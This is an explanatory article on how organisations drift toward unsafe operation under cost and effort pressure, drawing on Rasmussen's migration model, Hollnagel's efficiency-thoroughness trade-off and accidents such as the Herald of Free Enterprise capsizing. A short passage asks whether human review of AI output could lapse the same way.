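# Drift toward the boundary of safe operation under efficiency pressure

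## Accidents that no single decision caused

Drift toward the boundary of safe operation is the gradual loss of safety margin in an organisation that controls a hazard, such as a ship, a chemical plant or a railway. People under pressure to save money, time or effort change how they work in many small steps. Each step makes sense to the person who takes it, but nobody ever decides to accept the total risk. The idea belongs to safety science, the study of how accidents happen and how to prevent them, and has two main versions. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen described how management's demand for efficiency and workers' wish to save effort push everyday work toward the limit of safe operation. He illustrated his argument with the capsizing of a British ferry in 1987. Erik Hollnagel's 2009 account starts from the trade-off that people and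 organisations constantly make between efficiency and thoroughness.

### The loss of the Herald of Free Enterprise

At 18:05 on 6 March 1987, the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that vehicles board through large doors in the hull, left Zeebrugge, Belgium, for Dover with her bow doors open. She carried 459 passengers, 80 crew, 81 cars and 47 freight vehicles. About twenty minutes after sailing, she passed the outer harbour wall. Water flooded the car deck, and the ship lost stability and capsized within minutes. The official report of that year confirmed 188 deaths, 150 of them passengers. The British government's page on the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), now gives the death toll as 193.

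Mr Justice Sheen, who conducted the formal investigation, traced the open doors to three members of the crew. The assistant bosun, who was supposed to close them, went to his cabin when his superior released him from other work, fell asleep, and slept through the call to stations. The chief officer, who was in charge of loading that evening, had a duty to make sure the doors were secure before the ship left port. In practice, officers took this to mean seeing somebody at the controls, ready to close the doors. The master took the absence of any bad report as a sign that the ship was fit for sea. Every master who served on board did the same, and the ship's standing orders did not mention the doors.

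Sheen held all three men guilty of serious negligence, but he found the "underlying or cardinal faults" higher up, with directors who had not understood that they were responsible for the safe management of the ships. "From top to bottom the body corporate was infected with the disease of sloppiness," he wrote of the owners, Townsend Car Ferries. The company knew that some of its other ships had already gone to sea with bow or stern doors open. Managers had discussed a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) prints extracts from the inquiry that include their replies. One wondered about indicator lights to show whether the deck storekeeper was awake and sober. Another wrote that the bridge could assume that the man who shut the doors would report any problem. The managers concluded that the light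 was a "no go" and that the company should discipline anyone who left the doors open.

Rasmussen redrew the accident as a causal tree, a diagram that shows how separate conditions combine to produce an event. In this tree, the ship's poor stability and the crew's unsafe docking procedure join just before the capsizing. Several organisations contributed to the poor stability. The shipyard had added equipment that made the ship heavier, the designers had made their own stability analysis, truck companies routinely sent excess loads, and the passenger managers let too many people aboard. Other groups shaped the docking procedure. Engineers had designed the berths at Calais and Zeebrugge. Operations managers had moved the Herald to the Zeebrugge route, written her standing orders and put the crew under time pressure. The captain and crew had adapted with new working patterns and risky rules of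 thumb.

The papers before the court let us trace some of these causes to particular people. The crossing to Zeebrugge took four and a half hours, much longer than the one to Calais, so the officers had more time to rest. The company therefore put a master and two deck officers aboard, where the Calais run had a master, two chief officers and a second officer. The regulations allowed this. But nobody rewrote the standing orders, which dealt with the Calais run, so nobody settled how the smaller group should share the work of loading. One director said he thought it "more profitable" to leave the roles undefined and let them evolve. Thirty different deck officers served on the Herald between late September 1986 and early January 1987, and the ship went through seven changes of sailing schedule. Her captain complained to management that crew training and the checks of safety gear had suffered.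 On 6 March she was a quarter of an hour late. Fifteen minutes before departure, the chief officer took over the loading from the second officer, with whom he had been at odds.

The stability problems were also documented. The law requires a master to know his ship's draughts (how deep the hull sits in the water) and log them before sailing. One captain admitted to the court that in routine service nobody tried to read them, and that the figures in the official log were fictitious. Another warned the company that a ship of this class, using the single-deck berths at Zeebrugge, might leave port 400 tons overloaded and with her bow pressed down 1.4 metres. A director later said that a captain who was really worried would have come in and banged on his desk. A third captain proposed automatic draught recorders and got no answer.

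Extra passengers matter little on a ship with stability to spare, but the staff who let them aboard could hardly know how much of that reserve the shipyard, the designers and the hauliers had already used up. Rasmussen's central argument was that how far one person can safely go depends on what people in other departments have already done, and nobody can see all of those actions in the course of a day's work. He interpreted the court reports on the chemical disasters at Bhopal and Flixborough and on the Chernobyl reactor the same way.

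His tree needs to be read with care. Someone working backwards from a capsized ship will find branches that nobody could have picked out in advance, and Rasmussen and Svedung themselves remark that only the accident joins these activities into a pattern. Such a tree shows how the contributions combined on one evening, but not how many ferries with similar trees reached port. The managers at Townsend Car Ferries did make at least one decision about safety, when they considered the bridge light and refused it. But they were deciding only about that light, on the assumption that the man at the doors and the officer behind him were doing their jobs, and nobody had the job of considering the risk as a whole.

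Safety researchers use the term socio-technical system for the people, rules and equipment that together control a hazard. Rasmussen drew it as a stack of levels, with government at the top, then regulators and industry associations, the company, its management, its staff, and the hazardous process at the bottom. Laws, policies and plans pass down the stack, and reports on what is actually happening pass up. Cost pressure can act at any level. Rasmussen thought that the depressed shipping market of the 1980s had made insurers and national authorities compete for business, so they were no longer an effective check on shipowners.

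### Why "human error" explained so little

Accident reviews often conclude that human error was a determining factor in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. Rasmussen did not deny that people make mistakes, but he thought the finding was nearly meaningless because of how people do any job.

People who write instructions describe one task in isolation and order its steps in a way that looks rational from a desk. Workers have several tasks going at once, under limits of time and equipment that the writers did not foresee, and have to work out what the instructions leave out. So people practically never follow rules to the letter. Civil servants who want to strike without walking out do so by following the rules exactly. Even in nuclear power stations, where procedures leave little room for discretion, researchers have repeatedly found operators modifying their instructions, and Rasmussen considered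 these departures quite rational given the workload. Researchers throughout the field therefore distinguish work as written (the job that procedures and standing orders describe) from work as done (what people do to get through the day).

An investigator who compares written rules with actual practice after an accident will always find a violation. On the Herald of Free Enterprise, he would presumably have found much the same violations on any evening when the ship arrived safely, since every master aboard routinely assumed that all was well unless told otherwise. A violation that also occurs on safe voyages cannot by itself explain an accident.

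If the assistant bosun had woken up, the Herald would have sailed with her doors shut on 6 March, but she would still have had doubtful stability, made-up draught readings in her log, no door indicator light on the bridge and a master who assumed all was well unless told otherwise. Rasmussen argued that under conditions like these, some other ordinary slip would very likely have triggered the accident at another time. Nobody can test that claim on a single ship, but the company's earlier sailings with open doors lend it some support, because other crews had already made the same mistake and been luckier.

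Praetorius, Lundh and Lützhöft (2011), in *Learning from the past for pro-activity*, called the inquiry "rather person-centered" and reanalysed its evidence using a method of Hollnagel's. They broke the ship's operation into 34 functions, such as putting the chain in place or speaking to the assistant bosun. For each function, they identified the preconditions, the controls, the time available and how much performance varied. Much of the variation came from the organisation of work and from poor communication, both on board and between ship and shore. They concluded that the crew's errors were a symptom of those conditions, but acknowledged that they had found no new causes, because their only source was the inquiry's own report. "Person-centered" also seems a little unfair, since the judge blamed the company from top to bottom.

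The disagreement is more about remedies than facts. A manager who blames the man at the doors will discipline him, as Townsend's managers proposed. Praetorius and colleagues recommended a clear division of cargo duties, standing orders that fit the voyage, and a way for the crew to report what they lacked. Those measures would remain in place after the assistant bosun had left the company. Individual blame may well have been deserved, legally and otherwise, but the next crew can learn little from it.

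### Safeguards that lapse without notice

Engineers know that people slip, and they use defence in depth, several independent safeguards, so that one failure alone does not cause an accident. The Herald's doors had a similar arrangement. One man was to close them, an officer was to make sure he had, and the master answered for the whole ship.

When one safeguard lapses, the others still prevent an accident, so nobody notices and the omission seems harmless. Rasmussen concluded that where cost pressure dominates, the safeguards in such a system are likely to degenerate over time. This shrinks the margin between how people actually work and the safety boundary, beyond which they may lose control of the hazard. A ferry with only one working check on its doors can have the same record of safe crossings as a ferry with three. The checks may also be less independent than they look. Aboard the Herald,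 the master relied on the crew to report problems, so he heard nothing whether the man responsible for closing the doors had done his job or was asleep.

A British railway accident the following year shows a safeguard that consisted only of checking disappear in this way. On 27 November 1988, a technician rewiring a signal near Clapham Junction, in London, left an old wire connected at one end. Two weeks later, while replacing a relay in the same rack, he disturbed the wire, and it made a false connection. The next morning, the signal failed to stop a train from running into the back of another. A written British Rail instruction addressed exactly this danger by requiring a wire count, in which someone checks the connections after the work is finished.

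As Rasmussen and Svedung retell the inquiry, the technician had sixteen years' experience and a good reputation, but nobody had ever taught him to do a separate wire count. His supervisor trusted him and spent the shift doing manual work with another, overstretched team. The testing engineer did not realise that the count was his responsibility, because he had received the instruction without any explanation of how to apply it. His predecessor had glanced at the same document, disliked it, and doubted that he could do everything in it. The regional engineer above them had two assistants and too much work, and he left the testing to the staff on site. A reorganisation meant partly to cut administrative costs had replaced teams of three with one tester in each area. In the days before the crash, four drivers saw the signal behave oddly, and each thought of a harmless explanation. British Rail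 still formally required the wire count, but one person after another did not do it, for reasons that were mostly understandable.

Human review of the output of artificial intelligence (AI) systems is a safeguard of this kind. A reviewer examines what an AI system has produced or proposes to do, such as a change to a computer program or a payment to a supplier, and can reject it. Organisations arrange this in three ways. In the first, the reviewer must approve each action before it takes effect. In the second, the reviewer monitors actions as they happen and steps in when something looks wrong, which requires spotting the fault while there is still time to act. In the third, the reviewer reads summaries of completed work and can correct or undo a fault where that is still possible, but only if the summary mentions it. In all three, the reviewer spends time on every item, finds nothing wrong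 with most of them, and usually works alongside other protections such as automatic tests. Skipping a review will therefore have no visible effect on most days, like skipping a wire count. Could human review also disappear from an organisation without anyone deciding to remove it?

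## Rasmussen's model of migration toward the safety boundary

Rasmussen's 1997 paper relies on one diagram to explain how a safeguard like the wire count can disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. The diagram has no scale, units or equations, but its parts are clear enough to describe one at a time, and the argument behind them is specific enough to test.

### Three boundaries and the pressures between them

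All the ways a crew could run a ferry can be pictured as points on a sheet of paper, with similar ways close together. Rasmussen called this the space of possibilities. Three boundaries enclose the region in which the crew can carry on. Past the boundary to economic failure, the ferry costs more to run than it earns, and its owners will eventually withdraw it. Past the boundary to unacceptable workload, the crew cannot or will not keep up. The third is the safety boundary, which Rasmussen labelled the boundary of functionally acceptable performance.

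Two gradients, or steady pressures that make some ways of working more attractive than others, act inside this region. Managers create the cost gradient through budgets and timetables, which push work away from economic failure. Workers find the effort gradient by doing the job every day and learning which ways of doing it are less tiring, which pushes work away from overload. Together, the two gradients push work toward the remaining side of the region, the safety boundary.

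Work also varies for reasons that have little to do with either pressure. A lorry arrives late, a colleague is ill, or somebody tries a different loading order to see whether it works better. Rasmussen compared these local variations to the "Brownian movements" of gas molecules. On their own they would not move the work in any particular direction, but with the gradients acting on them, he expected a systematic migration toward the safety boundary.

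The diagram shows safety campaigns as a counter-gradient, pushing the other way. It also shows a perceived boundary some way short of the safety boundary, and workers treat this as the limit of acceptable practice. Rasmussen labelled the gap between the two boundaries the error margin. A crew that normally stays within the perceived boundary can stray past it by accident and still have some room before the safety boundary.

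That protection lasts only while the perceived boundary stays where it is. Richard Cook, an anaesthetist at the University of Chicago, later worked with Rasmussen to apply the model to hospitals. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes how the perceived boundary moves. It usually jumps inward after a painful and well-publicised accident. During a long quiet period it tends to creep outward, because organisations under pressure deliberately try working a little beyond it, which Cook and Rasmussen called "flirting with the margin". Usually no accident follows, and a way of working that used to be an exception becomes routine.

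When a team works outside its old limits, an observer has to find out whether the work or the limits moved. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* (2026) presents a way to tell these apart in software, where recorded histories show both how a system ran and when somebody revised its constraints. The method covers only the part of the model that an observer can record. The study left linking those constraints to service failures for later work, and without that link, a record of movement cannot show how close the system is to danger.

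In 1997 Rasmussen was writing about many people, each looking for a workable method within the limits of a particular job. The shipyard, the hauliers and the Herald's officers each adapted their work within different limits, and the ship's safety depended on the combined effect of those changes. *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a commentary on the diagram, remarks that it nevertheless looks like a map on which the whole system is a single point. Cook and Rasmussen did treat a hospital this way, as one moving "operating point".

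### Why small changes add up

The argument behind the diagram has four steps:

1. People can do almost any job in several ways that all get it finished.
2. They feel the cost and effort of each way every day.
3. They feel its danger rarely.
4. So when they try small variations, they tend to keep the ones that save money or effort, including those that use up some of the margin.

Most work leaves people choices, but Rasmussen allowed an exception where a technical system controls behaviour very tightly. Production in nuclear weapons factories in the early 1960s followed such a fixed plan that analysts could usefully describe any departure from it as an error. Engineers can create similar conditions on purpose. If a ferry's engines would not start with the bow doors open, the crew could not choose to sail that way. However, somebody would still have to maintain the switch that stops the engines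 from starting, and would have choices about how to do that job.

People feel pressure to reduce cost and effort every day, but it is less obvious that these pressures must lead toward danger, because they partly oppose each other. A company can save money by giving the crew more to do, and the crew can save effort by doing less. However, both can easily agree to drop work that produces nothing visible that day, such as a check that finds no fault. Rasmussen did not spell this out, but it seems the most likely reason why pressures from such different sources push in the same direction.

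Some cost savings make work safer. A simpler berth might save time and also leave fewer tasks to get wrong, so the cost gradient would push away from the safety boundary. Rasmussen also thought that people were guided by more than cost and effort, including the risk of failure and the joy of exploration. We therefore have to study a particular workplace to find out whether its pressures lead toward danger. Rasmussen himself wanted separate studies of particular types of system, each with its own work processes and hazards.

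Whether people can feel danger depends largely on the hazard. A driver can feel the car begin to skid. Rasmussen cited research in which drivers adapted to anti-lock brakes in a way that offset the intended safety gain, and another researcher's observation that drivers speed up when the road becomes too easy. He concluded that people tend to stay close to the point of losing control, guided by how the vehicle responds rather than by any estimate of risk. Drivers who can feel that they are near this point therefore have a reason to stop short of it, even if only just. At harbour speed, the Herald's officers could feel no comparable warning that the bow doors were open.

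Near misses can show people that they have strayed beyond the perceived safety boundary, and Cook and Rasmussen thought that people who realise this immediately try to get back inside it. But near misses are evidence about a limit that people have set for themselves. Cook and Rasmussen argued that only an accident gives unambiguous information about where the safety boundary is.

These premises lead to a one-way movement through a process rather like natural selection, which does not require anybody to prefer danger. Rasmussen reported from his field studies that it was very difficult to isolate separate decisions in familiar work. Experienced people choose among familiar alternatives, using only the information they need to tell them apart, rather than analysing the situation afresh. If two ways of loading a ship have always ended safely and one takes ten minutes less, people will distinguish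 them by the time they take. The slower method will look like a waste of time even if it is safer. A safer method that takes no extra time or effort will be adopted or dropped by chance, because nobody has a reason to keep it.

This still shows only a tendency. Professional pride, a strict inspector or the memory of a bad accident can all favour the slower method, and the net movement depends on which pressures are stronger. In his caption to the diagram, Rasmussen writes that behaviour will "very likely" migrate under "strong gradients", so it would be a mistake to quote him as having found that all organisations drift. The argument also depends more on the premise about danger than on the others, because if people could feel the loss of margin as directly as they feel a late departure, cost pressure alone would be much less likely to take them past the safety boundary.

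### Redundant safeguards and other people's limits

Defence in depth makes the loss of margin even harder to notice, because when one safeguard lapses, the others hide it.

Suppose that the man responsible for closing a ferry's doors leaves them open on one sailing in a hundred. Three independent checks follow, each of which detects 90 per cent of serious faults. All three will miss the open doors on one sailing in 100,000. If one check lapses, the remaining two will miss them on one in 10,000. A ferry that makes 1,000 sailings a year would then depart with open doors once a decade instead of once a century. Dropping the check would save the crew time on every sailing, and in nine years out of ten they would see no other difference.

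Now suppose a different person is responsible for each check. Each reasons that he can skip his own because the other two will keep the risk at one in 10,000. He is right as long as the others continue theirs. If all three skip their checks, the doors will be open on one sailing in a hundred, or ten times a year. That is a thousand times the original risk, although each man accepted only a tenfold increase.

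Each person's safety boundary on Rasmussen's diagram moves with other people's decisions. When the master stops asking questions, the boundary moves closer to the chief officer, even if the chief officer works exactly as he did the year before. Telling people to stay within their own limits is of little use when they never hear about the decisions that shift those limits.

Cook and Rasmussen described a hospital in which this dependence became visible for a few weeks. Near the end of a routine operation, a nurse called the recovery room to say that her patient was coming. The recovery room was full, partly because it was holding a patient who should have gone straight to intensive care. The intensive care bed was occupied by a patient well enough for an ordinary ward. The ward bed was occupied by a man who was ready to leave but was waiting for a relative to take him home, so the surgical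 team's next move depended on that relative.

They called this condition "going solid", after nuclear engineers' slang for a steam boiler that has filled completely with water and become hard to control. Hospitals normally have some slack, so a full unit can send patients to a neighbouring unit with room. Using up the slack saves money because the same fixed costs are spread over more patients, but it also lets small local delays affect the whole hospital. The hospital stayed solid for about five weeks, and senior managers ended up allocating individual beds.

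The psychologist James Reason reached a similar view of redundant safeguards by comparing major accidents. He considered it an enormous achievement that engineers had made many dangerous technologies able to withstand single failures, but he found that elaborate defences also made the system opaque to the people who controlled it. In the accidents he studied, several causes had to combine, none sufficient alone, and many had been present long before anyone noticed a problem.

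Redundant safeguards do not have to decay, however. In the ferry example, an inspector could have detected the lost check within a week by watching whether anyone did the check, although nobody could have detected it by counting departures with open doors. Rasmussen wrote that the safety case for a nuclear plant assumes that operators will verify the failure rates of the individual defences while the plant is running, since nobody can wait for a meltdown to find them out. He remarked that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," and an organisation that measures only accidents learns very little about whether its defences against them still work.

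### A random walk toward the boundary

The simple calculation below combines steady pressure with random variation to show what the Brownian analogy implies if taken literally. The calculation is not Rasmussen's, its numbers are invented, and it describes no real organisation.

Let the margin be *d* = 10 units. Every week, the way people work shifts at random, with a standard deviation of *σ* = 1 unit. The gradients add a net drift of *v* = 0.1 units a week toward the boundary. Mathematicians call the time until such a walk first touches the boundary its first-passage time, and for continuous movement they have exact formulas:

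- Mean time to reach the boundary: *d* / *v* = 10 / 0.1 = 100 weeks.
- Standard deviation of that time: √(*dσ*² / *v*³) = √(10 / 0.001) = 100 weeks.

The random shifts cancel out on average, so the mean time to reach the boundary is the distance of 10 units divided by the drift of 0.1 units a week, or 100 weeks. Without the shifts, every organisation under these pressures would reach the boundary in week 100. The shifts produce a large standard deviation. About 38 per cent of organisations would reach the boundary within the first year and half within 68 weeks, while about one in nine would still be short of it after 200 weeks. An organisation that has operated safely for nearly four years could therefore be under the same pressure as one that failed in its first year.

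The drift would also be very hard to detect. Over a year it adds up to 5.2 units, while the random shifts typically add up to about 7.2, so even a manager who could measure the margin perfectly every week could not tell whether the work was drifting or just varying. The accumulated drift matches the typical random movement only after 100 weeks, which is also the mean time to reach the boundary.

Halving the drift to 0.05 units a week doubles the mean time to 200 weeks. To do better, the organisation needs a counter-gradient stronger than the pressures it opposes. Suppose that it reverses the drift, so that work now moves away from the boundary at 0.1 units a week. A run of bad luck can still carry it across, with a probability of:

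- Chance of ever reaching the boundary: e^(−2*vd* / *σ*²) = e^(−2), or about 13.5 per cent.

The chance is exponential in the distance because a walk that covers 20 units against the drift must first cover 10 and then another 10. The chance of covering 20 units is therefore the chance of covering 10, multiplied by itself. The following variations on the example all start with a margin of 10 units.

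| Net drift per week | Weekly standard deviation | Chance of ever reaching the boundary | Mean time | Half have reached it by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 toward the boundary | 1 | 100% | 100 weeks | week 68 |
| 0.05 toward the boundary | 1 | 100% | 200 weeks | week 103 |
| None | 1 | 100% | infinite | week 220 |
| 0.1 away from the boundary | 1 | 13.5% | – | – |
| 0.1 away from the boundary | 0.5 | 0.03% | – | – |

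A campaign that exactly cancelled the gradients would not make the organisation safe, since random variation alone would eventually take it to the boundary. The mean time to reach it would be infinite, but only because a few random walks take an enormously long time. Once the drift has been reversed, halving the weekly variations cuts the chance of ever reaching the boundary from about one in seven to about one in 3,000, whereas doubling the margin would cut it only to about one in 55. Cook and Rasmussen made a similar point without the arithmetic, describing organisations that work close to the perceived boundary and rely on keeping their usual movements small to stay safe.

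The sketch is too pessimistic in some ways. People in real organisations notice some near misses and pull back, but the steps in this walk don't depend on its position. The sketch also treats first contact with the boundary as the end, although a crew that finds the doors open while still in the harbour can close them.

In other respects, the model is too optimistic. It keeps the boundary still, when other people's cost-cutting may be moving it closer. It includes only one actor, one kind of margin and small steps, whereas a hospital that has gone solid can move a long way in an afternoon. It also keeps the drift constant, although a bad financial year could double it. Since nobody has measured a margin in units like these for any ferry company, the figure of 100 weeks has no predictive value. Only the general pattern carries over to real cases. The same pressure produces very different safety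 records, and the movement is hard to detect while it is happening.

### Deliberate risk and inevitable accidents

In Rasmussen's model, people move toward the safety boundary simply by responding to the immediate pressures they face. The model does not assume that managers knowingly trade lives for money.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of operators who want to shorten the time an aircraft with automated controls spends on the runway. In clear weather on a large, dry runway, they might leave the controls engaged for longer, or allow the aircraft to stray further from the centre line than its safety case permits. (A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.) Traffic moves faster and nothing goes wrong, so nobody thinks of the change as a violation that has added risk. The paper calls this an operational trade-off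 rather than a deliberate attempt to subvert safety.

People may well know that they are breaking a rule, though. Rasmussen thought that commercial success under competition involves working at the fringes of accepted practice, and the hospitals that flirt with the margin do so on purpose. They deliberately cross the perceived boundary, but they do not know where the safety boundary is, and their experience so far suggests that it lies further out. This makes their conduct easier to understand without necessarily excusing it. The directors of Townsend Car Ferries had written warnings about overloading from one of their own captains, so it is hard to argue that they could not have known. Rasmussen also wanted investigators to ask whether decision-makers are committed to safety at all, so he did not rule out bad priorities.

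Rasmussen's model does not imply that accidents are inevitable, although it is also commonly misread that way. Some of his sentences encourage this misreading, especially his claim that if one cause had been removed, another would very likely have triggered the accident later. That claim concerns systems that cost pressure had already pushed close to the safety boundary and that stayed under the same pressure. It leaves open the possibility that the pressure could ease or that people could restore the safeguards.

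People can move toward a boundary without crossing it, and cross it without having an accident. Rasmussen wrote that an error or an accident may occur if the crossing is irreversible. *The Role of Error in Organizing Behaviour*, an earlier report from his laboratory, treats errors of various kinds as an inevitable effect of people adapting to changing conditions. On this view, safety depends on boundaries that people can cross and come back from. A trainee who can correct a mistake learns roughly where the limit is. The Herald's crew, by contrast, had only a few minutes between the first water on the car deck and the capsizing.

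*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, drew a practical lesson from the same research. Systems tend to migrate toward higher risk, but in a predictable way, so designers can prevent the movement or operators can detect it from early signs. The word "predictable" may be too strong. The random walk suggests that the direction of movement could be quite predictable while its timing is not, and early signs are useful only if they stand out from ordinary variation.

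Cook and Rasmussen's version of the model includes stable low-risk systems, organisations that move in small steps and stay well away from the safety boundary. It also includes stable high-risk systems, which move in small steps but operate near the boundary, and unstable systems, which can jump from low to high risk. A hospital that has gone ten years without an accident could belong to any of the three groups, and nobody could tell which from its accident record alone.

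## Hollnagel's efficiency-thoroughness trade-off

Rasmussen described how work shifts over months and years. Erik Hollnagel, who studied human performance and accidents at Linköping University in Sweden, focused on the moment when someone decides how much care to take over a job. A version of his idea, the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO), was online by January 2006, when Vinson (2006) quoted it in a blog post, *Failures and ETTO*. Hollnagel's book *The ETTO Principle* followed in 2009.

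### A choice between preparing and doing

In *The ETTO Principle*, a set of slides on air traffic with the same title as the book, Hollnagel (2013) defined the principle as the idea that people and organisations "practically always make a trade-off" between the resources "they spend on preparing an activity" (time and effort) and those "they spend on doing it" (time, effort and materials). The book's wording is slightly more cautious, with people making the trade-off "frequently – or always" in a passage that the blogger mamund (2014) copied out.

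In the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019), Hollnagel and Fiona Macleod defined efficiency as reaching an objective with as little time, money, material and effort as possible. They defined thoroughness as going ahead only when everything is in place for the activity to succeed without unwanted side effects.

Hollnagel concluded that nobody can maximise efficiency and thoroughness at the same time, and that no activity is likely to succeed without a minimum of each. AeroSafety World's *Push and Pull* (2009), a review of the book, repeats his example of a feeding bird, which will starve if it never puts its head down to find food and will sooner or later be eaten if it never looks up for predators.

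Efficiency and thoroughness can still improve together under the first consequence. A ferry crew with an indicator light for the bow doors can check them faster and more reliably than a crew that has to send somebody below. But the crew with the light must still decide how much time to spend on everything else.

People cut thoroughness until they meet the output goal when the demand for output is high, and cut efficiency until they meet the safety goal when the demand for safety is high. They may not notice that they are making this trade-off. Hollnagel and Macleod thought that individuals mostly follow habit, experience and the people around them, while organisations are more likely to consider the matter openly. Shortcuts are not always a sign of laziness. In *Resilience Engineering*, Baxter lists pressure from colleagues and the wish to keep some time in reserve for surprises among their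 causes.

### Rules of thumb for saving effort

*Understanding and using the ETTO principle* (Hounsgaard, 2018) lists seventeen of Hollnagel's rules of thumb for saving effort at work. Hollnagel's slides add mental habits, such as looking for information that confirms existing beliefs, and collective rules that a whole organisation follows. The table gives the main work rules and the collective ones, with everyday examples that are not Hollnagel's.

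| Who follows it | Rule | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | "It looks fine" | A cyclist glances at the tyres without pressing them |
| Individual | "It is normally OK, there is no need to check" | A cook serves a familiar soup without tasting it |
| Individual | "It is good enough for now" | A tenant wraps tape round a leaking pipe |
| Individual | "Doing it this way is much quicker" | A decorator stands on a chair instead of fetching the ladder |
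| Individual | "It looks like a Y, so it probably is a Y" | A guest takes the white crystals in an unlabelled jar for sugar |
| Individual, relying on others | "It will be checked later by someone else" | An author leaves the spelling to the editor |
| Individual, relying on others | "It has been checked earlier by someone else" | The editor skims a chapter because the author has revised it |
| Individual, relying on others | "If you don't say anything, I won't either" | Two colleagues leave early and neither mentions it |
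| Organisation | Negative reporting | A school assumes that a trip is going well because no teacher has phoned |
| Organisation | Reduce redundancy | A shop stops having a second person count the till |
| Organisation | Meet production targets | A garage finishes ten inspections a day because ten is the quota |
| Organisation | Double-bind | A restaurant tells its cooks to take no chances with hygiene, then times every order |

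The Human Diver's *Being Efficient?* (2022), a blog post for divers, explains two of Hollnagel's collective rules, negative reporting and the double-bind. Under negative reporting, people report only bad news and take silence to mean there is no problem. The master of the Herald worked this way. In a double-bind, the official policy is that safety comes first, but production takes priority whenever the two conflict.

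### The same shortcuts in success and failure

Controllers guiding arrivals into Frankfurt airport have standard wording for each instruction. Hollnagel's slides compare one standard message, which takes about 4.7 seconds to say, with a clipped version that takes 3.0 seconds. At peak times the airport receives more than 50 flights an hour, with about 14 transmissions for each, or about 700 in all. If every transmission took 4.7 seconds, the controllers would be speaking for 55 minutes of the hour, not counting the time pilots take to read instructions back. At 3.0 seconds they would be speaking for 35 minutes, so the shortcut helps the airport handle its traffic.

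The ground crews who push aircraft back from the gate also take shortcuts. They serve many airlines with different procedures, so they often use a general version instead of the official one. In one case described in the slides, the tug driver had received a thumbs-up while the pilots still had the parking brake on and were waiting for the order to release it. He began to push, felt resistance and applied more power, and the nose landing gear collapsed. Crews using a general procedure had presumably moved many aircraft without trouble before then.

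Hollnagel's central thesis is that success and failure come from the same adjustments, and he wrote that making the trade-off is "never wrong in itself". Like Rasmussen, he thought that people can rarely follow instructions to the letter. They are short of time and information, so the adjustments they make are approximate. These are usually close enough, but occasionally several of them combine in a way that nobody foresaw, and people call a shortcut an error only when that happens.

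Hollnagel was right that a shortcut does not separate the bad day from the good ones, but a shortcut that is common on good days can still be dangerous. Suppose a crew takes one on half its shifts and it makes an accident ten times as likely. Ten out of every eleven accidents will then happen on shortcut shifts. Yet if the risk on those shifts is one in 10,000, then 9,999 of every 10,000 shortcut shifts will end safely.

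"Never wrong in itself" also seems too favorable a description of some trade-offs. Hollnagel retold a case from a 1931 book on industrial accidents, in which a circular-saw operator lost his thumb because he pushed a board past the blade with his fingers instead of the stick provided. He had done this about twenty times a day for three months, more than 1,500 times, without injury. If using the stick took five seconds, he had saved a little over two hours. We can't determine the true odds from a single accident, but few people would knowingly risk a thumb to save two hours, and anyone who knew the odds could have judged it a bad trade-off on the first day. The operator did not know them, and each day without injury encouraged him to think they were better than they were.

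Hollnagel contrasted his approach with one he called Safety-I, which looks only for the causes of failures and removes them. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, replied that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. If she is right, Hollnagel described their work unfairly, but his claim about shortcuts could still be true.

### How managers pass the trade-off down

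Managers often ask people to be both fast and fully careful. The Loss Prevention Bulletin article calls this the ETTO fallacy, and adds that managers really want people "to be thorough when with hindsight it was wrong to be efficient".

A manager can pass the trade-off down to a worker by fixing the output and the standard of care without providing enough time for both. The worker then has to decide which one to give up. The manager may never hear about a shortcut that works, and if something goes wrong, can point to a written rule that the worker broke.

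A similar trade-off arose on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform. At the end of the day shift, maintenance supervisors had to meet the lead production operator to discuss unfinished jobs. The production crews held their own handover at the same time, and it took priority, so the supervisors signed the permits for their jobs and left them on the operator's desk. In 1988, crew members restarted a pump that was still under maintenance, and the fire and explosion that followed killed 165 men aboard. The missed meetings were not the whole explanation, since the inquiry found wider faults in the permit system. But the supervisors could not have met the operator without delaying the handover, and a manager could have resolved the conflict by rescheduling either meeting.

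The targets of SESAR, a European programme to modernise air traffic control, raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. The programme aimed to triple capacity, make flying ten times safer, halve costs and cut environmental impact by 10 per cent. New equipment might achieve some of this, but controllers would have to make up any shortfall in capacity by saving time themselves, perhaps by cutting another second from each message.

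Managers also make trade-offs, which Hollnagel thought were at least as important as those operators make. In another passage that mamund quotes, Hollnagel pointed out that managers are often far from the actual work, with scattered information and too little time. They may set a target without looking closely enough to see that it is impossible.

### Two checkers who rely on each other

Two pharmacists check prescriptions one after the other. The first can tell herself that someone else will check later, and the second that someone already has. Suppose 100 of the prescriptions contain a serious fault. A careful pharmacist working alone has a catch rate of 90 per cent, so she misses 10 of them. Two equally careful pharmacists would miss only one between them, provided their errors are independent.

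The first pharmacist now eases off and catches only 60 per cent of faults. As long as the second still catches 90 per cent, the pair will miss only 4 faults in 100, far fewer than one careful person would miss alone. The second can reason the same way. If both ease off, each misses 40 per cent of the faults that reach her, and 16 in 100 get past both.

| Arrangement | Catch rate of each person | Faults missed out of 100 |
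|---|---|---|
| One careful checker | 90% | 10 |
| Two careful checkers | 90% | 1 |
| Two who ease off a little | 70% | 9 |
| Two who ease off more | 60% | 16 |
| Two who ease off a little and skip the same part | 70% | 21 |

Two people who each catch less than about 68 per cent of faults do worse than one careful person. In the last row, the pair does worse even though each pharmacist catches 70 per cent, because 20 of the 100 faults are in a part of the prescription that neither reads. Each catches 70 of the remaining 80, so together they miss all 20 unread faults and about one other.

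Neither pharmacist is likely to notice. While the first is careful, the second finds only 9 faults in perhaps thousands of prescriptions, which makes her check look like a waste of time. If the first becomes less careful, she will not find out what she missed unless the second tells her.

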